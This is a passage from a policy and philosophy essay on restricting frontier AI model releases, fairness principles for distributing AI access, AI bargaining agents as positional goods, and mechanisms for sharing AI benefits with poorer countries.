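This defence applies only partly to the April restriction. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare, which is a good reason to start with a small group. But Anthropic decided when to announce the model and knew beforehand what it could do, so it had time to write down its selection criteria. It could have published them while keeping the flaws secret until someone repaired them.

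The government had a better case for acting quickly in June. It had learned of a possible weakness in a model that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people. Officials did not have to be certain before they acted, because if the weakness had been serious, each day of delay could have led to attacks that nobody could undo, while users would lose a few days of work if the suspension was a mistake.

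But acting without an explanation becomes harder to justify as time passes. The controls lasted 18 days, which was long enough to investigate the report and explain the decision in general terms. Keeping the details from the public was also no reason to keep them from Anthropic, which needed them to repair the safeguards. And although an emergency is a reason to stop everyone from using a dangerous capability, it doesn't explain why Germans should lose access when Americans keep it.

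The government asked for the limit on GPT-5.6 while it was still building a system for testing new models, and it did not point to any particular weakness. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) put the strongest version below the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and described a cheaper version, Terra, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public. The limit covered all three versions. Holding Terra back seems to have prevented little harm, although OpenAI also reported strong gains for every version on one hacking test.

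OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. By the public launch 13 days later, Altman was more positive, saying the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A two-week delay for testing is a modest burden that would be easy to defend under a published rule that applied to every developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* pointed out that no such binding standard existed in July.

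A law could let the government suspend a model immediately in an emergency, provided that it told the developer why on the same day. The suspension would end after 14 days unless an independent reviewer, cleared to see secret evidence, agreed to extend it. Under such a law, the order of 12 June would have needed a reviewer's approval to continue past 26 June, the day the government began to readmit Americans but no one else.

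## Which release policy do different principles of fairness favour?

How widely a government should let a model spread depends partly on which principle of distributive justice it accepts. Explaining every suspension and hearing every appeal would not settle the question. Rawls's principles are a natural place to start, because Gabriel has worked out what they imply for AI.

### Rawls's principles and AI

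Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic structure, his term for its main institutions, including the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. Outside these institutions, people may mostly pursue their own aims. Gabriel counts only three mentions of technology in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls's main work, but argues that the basic structure now consists of people and machines working together. If a court relies on software to decide who gets bail, the software has to meet the same standards of justice as the court.

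Rawls applied his principles both to institutions that deeply affect people's life chances and to those that society needs to maintain "background justice". Many deals that are each fair on their own can add up to an inequality so large that some people must accept whatever terms the rich offer them. Welfare and credit rules can help prevent this, and algorithms now make or shape many of the decisions under these rules.

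Gabriel uses the difference principle to set a minimum test for AI systems in these institutions. However efficient a system is, it must not leave the worst-off people worse off than before. The full principle is stricter and requires the system to make them as well off as any alternative design could. He adds that redistributing money afterwards cannot repair some losses, especially of self-respect. For example, a benefits office whose software treats every claimant as a suspected cheat humiliates people even if it pays them in full.

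This argument applies better to AI used inside institutions than to access to a general-purpose model. Gabriel himself finds the case for applying the principles to other AI systems inconclusive. Sharp and colleagues, who include Gabriel, discuss one way to extend them, universal basic agency. It treats access to AI agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something useful for almost any plan of life, like income or basic rights. All citizens would then have a right to agents of adequate quality, even if some people had better ones or more. Most people can manage without an agent at present, but the idea will become more convincing if courts, banks and tax offices start to expect people to use one.

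Nagel and others would apply these principles only within a state, partly because the world lacks institutions such as a common tax system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their critics reply that justice may require people to create the missing institutions.

O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we must say why inequality is bad before we can settle how far equality should extend. If unequal access to AI is bad because it lets one party exploit another, it matters wherever their AI agents bargain, including between a Kenyan coffee cooperative and a European buyer. If it is bad because citizens who live under the same laws deserve equal treatment from their state, the gaps inside each country matter more.

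### What should be equal?

Giving everyone the same AI account could make their use of AI equal. Equal capability, in Sen's sense, would also require extra help for people who need it, such as a voice service for a farmer who cannot read.

Equal benefit would mean that people's lives go equally well. The usual objection is that this rewards expensive tastes. Someone who is content only when AI makes feature films for him would get more computing power than someone who is happy with recipes, and few people would call that fair. Capability avoids this problem because it concerns what people can do, regardless of how satisfied they are. It also fits the philosopher Alex John London's argument in *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that justice should secure everyone's real freedom to form, pursue and revise a plan of life.

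For health advice or schooling, capability therefore seems the best thing to equalise. But in a dispute over rent, a tenant could have an excellent AI agent and still lose because the landlord's is better. Bargaining power matters in that case, and it depends on what both sides have.

### A good whose value depends on what others have

A good is positional if its value to one person depends on how much of it other people have. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the example of education, since a degree helps more in getting a job when fewer applicants have one. Cass (2023) explains in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* that education is only partly positional, because learning a subject is also worthwhile for its own sake. AI is also partly positional. A tool that teaches a child fractions works just as well if her neighbours have it too, but an agent that negotiates her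 parents' rent is worth less if the landlord has a better one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this kind of advantage among 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each had an AI agent that bought and sold belongings for them without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, participants had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price.

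The participants did not notice that Haiku was getting them worse deals. They rated its deals as fair as Opus's, and of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These were volunteers trading snowboards and ping-pong balls with colleagues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to rents or wages. But if people cannot tell that a weak agent is costing them money, they are unlikely to complain or switch.

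*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found, in simulated consumer markets, that people with weaker agents stood to lose significant amounts of money to people with stronger ones. But in a larger experiment, better models created more value for the two sides together. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest model achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations. So part of the gain from better agents is not positional, because both sides avoid bad deals.

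A stronger model did not always get the larger share, though. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. How patient each agent was told to be accounted for 90% of the differences in shares that Liang and Xu could trace to their experimental settings. A company that tests its instructions carefully might therefore get a larger share than a customer with the same model. But Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so it is unclear how much instructions matter in ordinary trade. Equal access to models would reduce differences in bargaining power but probably not remove them.

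Lawsuits are more positional still, because one side usually wins what the other loses. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to make each legal task cheaper but increase the number of tasks needed to win. Computers had already made documents easier to search, but lawyers used their growing volume to burden opponents. One association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants handed over more than 1,000 pages for each page shown at trial.

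Even in court, a basic tool can greatly help people who would otherwise have none. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. A free chatbot that helped them respond could prevent some of these losses, even if the creditor had a much better one. The difference in quality between the two chatbots would matter more once both sides were contesting the case.

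A court can also make the advantage less valuable. If it limited each side to 20 pages, a landlord with 100 agents would gain much less from them. Cass calls this approach "depositionalization", and for a general-purpose model its benefit is that it works without restricting the model's other uses.

### Four policies compared

Suppose a developer has a new model that is both useful and dangerous, and the world consists of three groups of equal size: rich, middle and poor. Before the model appears, their welfare scores are 100, 40 and 10. These invented scores measure how well people's lives go rather than their incomes, and each unit is an equal benefit to whoever gets it, as in the examples in Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995).

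Under open release, the developer publishes the weights at once. The middle group does best under this policy because it has the engineers and computers to adapt the model. The poor gain 6 units from using it but lose 4 in expected harm, mainly from attacks on badly defended hospitals and ministries. Under staged release, the poor wait longer for the benefits but face less danger. Under restriction alone, only vetted organisations use the model, and nearly all of them belong to the rich group. Restriction with transfers adds payments from the rich group, which gives up 7 units while the other groups gain 9, because the same money does more for people who have less.

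| Policy | Rich | Middle | Poor | Total | Gap between rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 120 | 52 | 12 | 184 | 108 |
| Staged release | 116 | 48 | 14 | 178 | 102 |
| Restriction alone | 125 | 42 | 10 | 177 | 115 |
| Restriction with transfers | 118 | 46 | 15 | 179 | 103 |

All four policies pass Gabriel's minimum test, since none leaves the poor group with a score below 10. The principles favour different policies, and some of these results change if the expected harm turns out to be zero, which raises the poor group's score under open release from 12 to 16.

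| Principle | Best policy with 4 units of expected harm | Best policy with none |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Open release | Open release |
| Smallest gap between rich and poor | Staged release | Staged release |
| Highest score for the worst off | Restriction with transfers | Open release |
| Everyone reaches 15 | Restriction with transfers | Open release or restriction with transfers |

Open release produces the largest total, but after counting the harm, only 2 of the 34 extra units go to the poor. A utilitarian, who cares only about the total, would accept that.

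Staged release is the most equal policy only if equality is measured by the difference in scores rather than their ratio, and then by just one unit. The rich group scores 8.3 times as much as the poor group under staged release and 7.9 times as much under restriction with transfers, so someone who cared about the ratio would choose restriction with transfers. Most people value both equality and the total. Moving from open to staged release would reduce both the total and the gap by 6, and Parfit thinks there is no principled way to decide whether such a trade is worthwhile, so people can only say that it seems right to them.

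The difference principle gives strict priority to the worst off, so it favours the policy with the highest score for the poor, however much the other groups lose. Parfit's version only gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Open release gives the rich and middle groups 8 more units in total than restriction with transfers does, and the poor 3 fewer. On Parfit's version, open release is therefore better unless a unit for the poor counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as a unit for anyone else.

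Which policy the sufficiency principle favours depends on where the line for having enough is set. At 12, three of the four policies would bring everyone up to it, and at 20 none would. The principle also makes the dispute over borders less important, because a philosopher who thinks equality is required only within a state may still hold that everyone in the world should have enough. With the line at 15, that philosopher would choose the same policy as someone who applied the difference principle worldwide.

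People who accept the same principle can therefore disagree about release because they disagree about how much harm cyberattacks would do. Strict priority favours open release if the expected harm to the poor is below 1 unit, while the largest total favours it if the harm is below 9. If the harm is between 1 and 9, the two principles favour different policies, and better evidence will not change that. Nobody can estimate the harm precisely, which is also a problem when deciding how long to delay a release.

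### Levelling down

Before the model appeared, the gap between rich and poor was 90, smaller than under any of the four policies. Someone who cared only about that gap would suppress the model. That would leave the rich 16 units worse off than under staged release, the middle group 8 and the poor 4. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off.

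An objection to egalitarianism is that if inequality is bad in itself, suppressing the model would be an improvement in at least one respect, although it would be better for nobody. Moderate egalitarians reply that they also value welfare and so would never choose such an outcome. Parfit (2012) does not think this reply is enough, because a moral theory should also be right about what counts in an outcome's favour. Giving priority to the worst off avoids the objection, since it gives no reason to suppress a model that would help the poor. People who object to inequality only when it results from unfair treatment can also avoid the objection.

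A policy can make the rich worse off without levelling down. Moving from open to staged release takes 4 units each from the rich and middle groups, but the poor gain 2. A critic can say that the losses are too large, but not that nobody benefits. A developer that withholds a model to prevent an epidemic isn't levelling down either, because its aim is to prevent harm.

Positional goods provide the best defence of taking advantages away. Taking away a landlord's superior legal agent helps his tenant, who then has a better chance of winning a dispute between them. For this reason, people who care only about the worst off, or about everyone having enough, may also support equality in such goods. Votes are the clearest case, since taking away some people's second vote gives everyone else's votes more weight.

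The philosopher Christopher Freiman replies in *Priority and Position* that positional goods give no robust reason to level down. Unequal education, for example, may lead to new industries and better jobs for people with less schooling. This reply is strong in the case of AI, because the model that helps the landlord in court may also help a laboratory find a malaria drug. Keeping the model from everyone would protect the tenant but might deny patients the drug. A page limit on court filings would protect her with much less harm to others.

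### What the scores leave out

Relational egalitarians think the main point of equality is that people can deal with each other as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others. Welfare scores can leave this out. The poor score 15 under restriction with transfers, but if the rich can stop the payments whenever they like, the poor depend on their goodwill. Under open release, the poor score 12 but have a copy of the model that nobody can take away. Someone who cares enough about domination could reasonably prefer open release despite the lower score.

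Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might allow only weaker versions of agents to be sold abroad. Foreigners could take this as a sign that the exporting government considers them less important, even if the weaker version met most of their needs. They would have less reason to complain if the missing capability were dangerous and the government also withheld it from most of its own citizens.

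The scores also don't show how harm is distributed. An expected loss of 4 units could mean that every poor person loses 4, or that each has a one-in-four chance of losing all 16. The average is 12 either way, but in the second case three-quarters of the group would be above the sufficiency line of 15 and the rest would have nothing.

The scores also don't measure whether anyone agreed to the risk. Gabriel cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that when a technology has a large enough effect, citizens have a right to influence decisions about it. By that standard, a developer should consult the people most exposed to the danger before an open release, even if it expects them to gain overall, and should consult those who would go without before restricting a model.

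The score for restriction with transfers assumes that the rich actually pay. If they don't, the policy becomes restriction alone and the poor get 10. When the chance of payment is *q*, their expected score is

10 + 5*q*

Strict priority then favours this policy over staged release, which gives the poor 14, only if *q* is above 80%. With the harm included, it favours the policy over open release if *q* is above 40%. If *q* is 50%, the poor could expect 12.5, which is less than under staged release. A government that asks poorer countries to accept restriction in return for a share of the gains should therefore make a commitment that its successors would find hard to reverse.

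## Can the benefits be shared while dangerous capabilities stay restricted?

Whether a poorer country should accept restriction depends on what it would get in return and how likely it is to get it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things that rich countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the proceeds. A university in Malawi, for example, might get free computing time, a discounted subscription, or a grant that it could spend on AI or on other needs, such as building repairs.

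A grant gives a university more flexibility than computing time or a subscription to an AI model, and is less likely to spread dangerous capabilities. Computing time is riskier because someone could use it to train or run a model without safeguards. With a subscription, the developer can watch for misuse and stop it, but can also cut the university off.

### Why would a state agree to share?

Some people want benefit sharing to help poor countries grow or run their own affairs. The states that would have to pay are more likely to act out of self-interest. A government that helps finance data centres abroad wins customers for its own companies, and perhaps allies who will help enforce its export controls. The US has done a little of this. According to Dennis and colleagues, its export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American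 AI.

Sharing access also creates customers and can protect whoever shares it. Defensive AI in one country's hospitals may stop an attack from spreading to hospitals in another. The US already gives other governments, including China's, data that helps them avoid satellite collisions.

Self-interest is a weaker argument for sharing money. The main argument is that a country assured of a share in the gains has less reason to rush to build its own advanced AI and cut corners on safety. Sharing technology could have the opposite effect by bringing a country that is behind close enough to think it could win, according to some models of AI competition that Dennis and colleagues cite. A government worried about a race should therefore prefer to send money, but that is also the hardest kind of sharing to persuade voters to accept. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target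 of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

### Six mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who decides | What risk it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap or free models with safeguards | Donors, the developer or its richer customers | Mainly the developer | Misuse, if the safeguards fail |
| Shared computing | Governments, development banks, foundations | Whoever runs the pool | Users may train or run unsafe models |
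| Open models below a danger threshold | The developer; users pay to run them | The developer, or a regulator that sets the threshold | Permanent if the threshold is too high |
| Restricted models run on a country's behalf | Donors or the supplier | The operator | The operator learns the client's weaknesses |
| Windfall commitments | The company's shareholders | A trust or other body that the company names | None directly |
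| A tax on AI use | AI companies, their customers or both | The government of the country where people use the AI | None directly |

Charging less in poorer countries is the easiest of these to start. Netflix and Microsoft already do it, because selling at a lower price earns them more than not selling at all. In August 2025, OpenAI began selling a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Customers in rich countries may disguise their location to get the lower price, and developers that lose money may not want to cut prices further. Sales at low prices also show that people will buy AI, but not that it helps them. There is better evidence of benefit for particular tools, such as Ghana's mathematics tutor, so a donor with limited money should probably subsidise those before general subscriptions.

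The usual model for shared computing is CERN's computing grid, which serves more than 12,000 scientists. Gill and Dhar credit its success to years of investment in rules, user authentication and governance as well as hardware. An AI pool would need to be stricter, because physicists' data is not dangerous. Its operators could classify what each user's computers are doing and look for signs that someone is training a high-risk model. But users might object to a foreign cloud company monitoring their work. Chips are also of little use without people who can program them, and only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022.

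People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Setting a threshold for which models are safe to release openly is difficult, because nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. A cautious developer could wait to publish its model until equally capable open models exist. That would add little risk, but also less benefit than an earlier release.

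A country can also benefit from a restricted model without anyone there using it. A security firm could run Mythos on the software of Malawi's electricity supplier and send back repairs, which would give criminals in Lilongwe no advantage. But the supplier would have to show a foreign firm its code, and questions about access to European systems helped complicate ENISA's talks with Anthropic. In Project Glasswing, the nearest thing to a trial, repairs to open-source software lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. A service for poorer countries would therefore have to include people to make and install the repairs.

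### Sharing the money

Under a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Suppose it promises 20% of profits above 0.1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $120 billion, and a company that makes $160 billion owes $8 billion. The promise is easy to make because the company owes nothing until its profits pass the threshold. But a company that rich will also be most able to escape the promise.

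OpenAI's history shows that a company can abandon a plan to share its profits. It originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted reports that it planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. It did so that October, and the nonprofit instead received a stake of about a quarter in the company. That stake may prove very valuable, but the cap was removed before it could be tested.

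Huang and Manning object more broadly, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, that by the time anyone needs large-scale redistribution, the people who control the AI economy may be powerful enough to avoid it. They would rather spread skills, computing power and ownership before the wealth is concentrated. Their example is Norway, which asserted its rights over North Sea oil early and now taxes it at 78%. But Norway's oil was in its own waters, an advantage Malawi lacks.

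A tax would not depend on a company's goodwill. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the tokens that developers bill for. If a company bills a Kenyan customer $1 and the rate is 10%, it owes Kenya 10 cents, wherever the model runs and wherever the company records its profits. Only final customers' use would count, so a company that uses AI to make something else would not be taxed on it. Cloud companies would check the token counts in up to three steps:

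1. They try to verify the count from outside the model.
2. If that fails, they apply a standard rate based on average use.
3. If that fails too, they inspect the system from the inside.

The tax would leave much of the inequality between countries in place. People in rich countries use AI far more, so most of the revenue would go to rich governments. If companies added the tax to their prices, Kenya's revenue would come from Kenyans. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer receives no bill, and Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so they want different rates. They present the tax as a subject for research and recognise that the leading AI powers might block it.

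A rich country could avoid the first two problems by taxing AI companies at home and sending some of the money abroad, but this would have the same weakness as other foreign aid.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement to trade restraint for technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help in using it, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

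The bargain has achieved a good deal. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs technical projects in its member states. But all five recognised powers still have their weapons more than half a century later, and Dennis and colleagues observe that the treaty's lasting inequality has become more contentious over time. In 2008, the main supplier countries opened nuclear trade to India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons. Countries that had given up the option of a bomb in exchange for such trade could fairly question what they had gained.

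India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A shared cluster of chips, like a reactor, can be used for peaceful or dangerous purposes. A hospital that receives radioactive material for treating cancer, however, cannot make a nuclear bomb with it. Running a restricted AI model for a country and giving it only the results is more like supplying the hospital than supplying the reactor, which is a point in favour of this approach.

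The comparison is less encouraging for the poorest countries. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, so it was worth offering them benefits in return for restraint. The US gains nothing from a promise by Malawi not to build advanced AI, because Malawi cannot build it anyway. Malawi could offer other things, such as help in stopping chip smuggling or a vote at the UN, but a bargain based on restraint mostly rewards countries that are already fairly capable.

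### Cheaper medicines

Tiered pricing means charging rich countries more than poor ones for the same product. In 2000, a year of combination HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. Several drug companies offered discounts to poor countries that year, but competition from a generic manufacturer brought prices down much further. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. Open-weight models may put similar pressure on AI prices if developers keep publishing good ones.

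Medicines had the same resale problem as AI subscriptions. In 2002, traders took HIV drugs that GlaxoSmithKline had discounted for Africa and sold them in Europe. Countries can also become too rich to qualify for discounts while many of their people are still poor. Gavi, the international alliance that subsidises vaccines, withdraws its support in stages as national income rises.

The worst failure came during the Covid-19 pandemic. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply. India, home to the factory COVAX relied on most, held back exports for months when its own cases surged. The factory had a contract, but the Indian government could stop the shipments, just as the US government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest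 models in June 2026.

### The UN fund and India's processors

A UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in September 2024. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes starting it with $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go first to countries with almost no AI expertise, unreliable electricity and usually no national strategy. The aim is for them to have basic capacity in computing, data, skills and models within two to four years. A committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess its investments.

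Contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, or $100 million to $500 million on $1 trillion of transactions. The United Nations points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other countries required airlines to collect that charge, so it is better evidence for a levy than for donations.

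The fund has moved slowly. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit in Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July the president of the General Assembly said that the fund would not be set up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). That month Guterres promised recommendations soon (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*), and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a separate UN training network. In September he was still calling for the fund (dpa-AFX, 2026, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*).

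Guterres's term as UN chief ends on 31 December, and the US has cut its UN funding (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). Participants at a November summit in Barbados proposed a smaller plan, in which governments, companies and foundations would pay for shared regional pools of processors (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

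India subsidised computing without waiting for the UN. It could act alone because it has one treasury and one set of rules, but its scheme covers only India. At the $25,000 that a specialised chip cost in early 2025, India's 38,000 subsidised processors would cost $950 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. That is almost a third of Guterres's $3 billion target for the UN's plan. The $3 billion, divided equally among 40 countries over four years, would give each about $19 million a year. That could pay for training, local data and some rented computing, but not for a national AI industry.

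### Is buying computing power a good use of the money?

Poor governments may do better by using AI than by owning the hardware it runs on. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that public debt leaves many of them little room for expensive AI programmes, but that they can still adopt the technology. He adds that they often measure the full cost of such programmes poorly. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* adds that the loudest advocate of national AI systems is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips those systems need.

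India's translation service, Bhashini, shows what adoption can do. It handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, so a pensioner in Odisha can file a complaint in Odia, according to The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026). Heavy use doesn't prove that services have improved, but people are unlikely to keep using a translator that doesn't work. Many countries still lack what they need to build such a service. Leading speech-recognition systems get more than 60% of words wrong in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours, compared with less than 6% in English, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). Recording and transcribing Yoruba speech would cost far less than a data centre and would do very little to spread dangerous capabilities.

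Governments could also pay for AI adoption out of their existing purchasing budgets. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) puts public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries at about $5.4 trillion a year. A tenth of 1% of that would be $5.4 billion, more than the UN fund's target. But large middle-income countries account for much of this spending, so the poorest countries would still need outside money.

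The opposing view is that a country that only buys AI stays dependent. *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, calls software without control of the hardware a "dependency trap". It also warns that hosting foreign data centres may use up a country's water and electricity without giving it any of the processing power. This is a good reason to bargain for a share of that processing power, but a weaker one for buying chips, because a government that buys Nvidia's processors still depends on Nvidia for the next ones. If its main fear is losing a service that hospitals rely on, it needs enough computers to run an open model for them, which is a much smaller purchase.

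### Can developers separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones?

All of this assumes that a developer can share the useful part of a model and hold back the rest. Dennis and colleagues doubt that this is easy, and suspect that a version with no capabilities relevant to national security might be worth much less.

Some dangerous capabilities are easier than others to restrict without losing the benefits. A teacher, a farmer or a tax office almost never needs detailed help with modifying viruses, so blocking it barely affects them. Hacking is harder to isolate, because a model that is good at repairing software must also be good at finding its flaws. A filter then has to distinguish requests by the user's intent, and it will sometimes block an honest programmer. Anthropic's public and restricted versions of the same model show that a developer can sell most of a model's abilities while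 limiting the riskiest, but someone who gets past the safeguards can use all of them.

The objection therefore only slightly weakens the case for plans to provide tutoring, translation and medical advice, which can often use weaker or narrower systems. It matters more to a country that wants a software industry or needs to defend its own networks. Such a country has a reason to seek vetted access for its engineers, and a safeguarded chatbot would be a poor substitute.

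### What would make a promise hard to break?

A promise to share AI can fail because a new government dislikes it, because investors object, or because an emergency makes the giver want everything for itself. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around the promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had promised anything. The giver could also threaten to withdraw the benefits to extract concessions.

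Contracts help if breaking them is expensive. Suppose a government would save $100 million by ending a programme early, but has placed $150 million with an outside trustee who will pay it to the recipients if the programme stops. The government would then lose money by ending the programme. Gavi has used a related method. Donor countries made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges. The vaccines arrived early, and later governments had to repay the investors. According to the United Nations, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An AI fund could raise money in the same way, but chips go out of date in about five years, so it would be unwise to spend 20 years of pledges on them.

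A contract with a company is weaker, because the company's government can forbid it to deliver. The recipient could ask for compensation in that case, and for a working open model to switch to.

Shared control would make it harder for one country to end the arrangement. A single foreign ministry could not shut down a computing pool if the recipients had seats on the body that ran it and the machines were in several of their countries. A worldwide version looks unlikely for now. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The regional pools proposed in Barbados would need less agreement, but someone would still have to sell them chips.

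A country with several suppliers depends less on any one supplier's promises. According to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), China, India and the Gulf states are giving poorer countries more choice. A country keeps that choice only if it refuses deals that tie it to one company's cloud or forbid it to develop competing models.

The most reliable promise is one that the giver has already carried out. Nobody can take back an engineer's training, a Yoruba dataset or a downloaded model. In the invented example of the four release policies, the poor group scored 10 under restriction and 15 if the rich paid the transfers in full. If the rich hand over a share *a* of the transfers at the start, and the chance that they pay the rest is *q*, the poor group's expected score is

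10 + 5 × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*]

If there is a 50% chance that the rich will pay the help they promise, they would have to hand over more than 60% of it at the start for the poor to expect more than the 14 they would get from staged release. A country that doubts a promise of help can therefore ask for most of the help before it agrees to the restriction.
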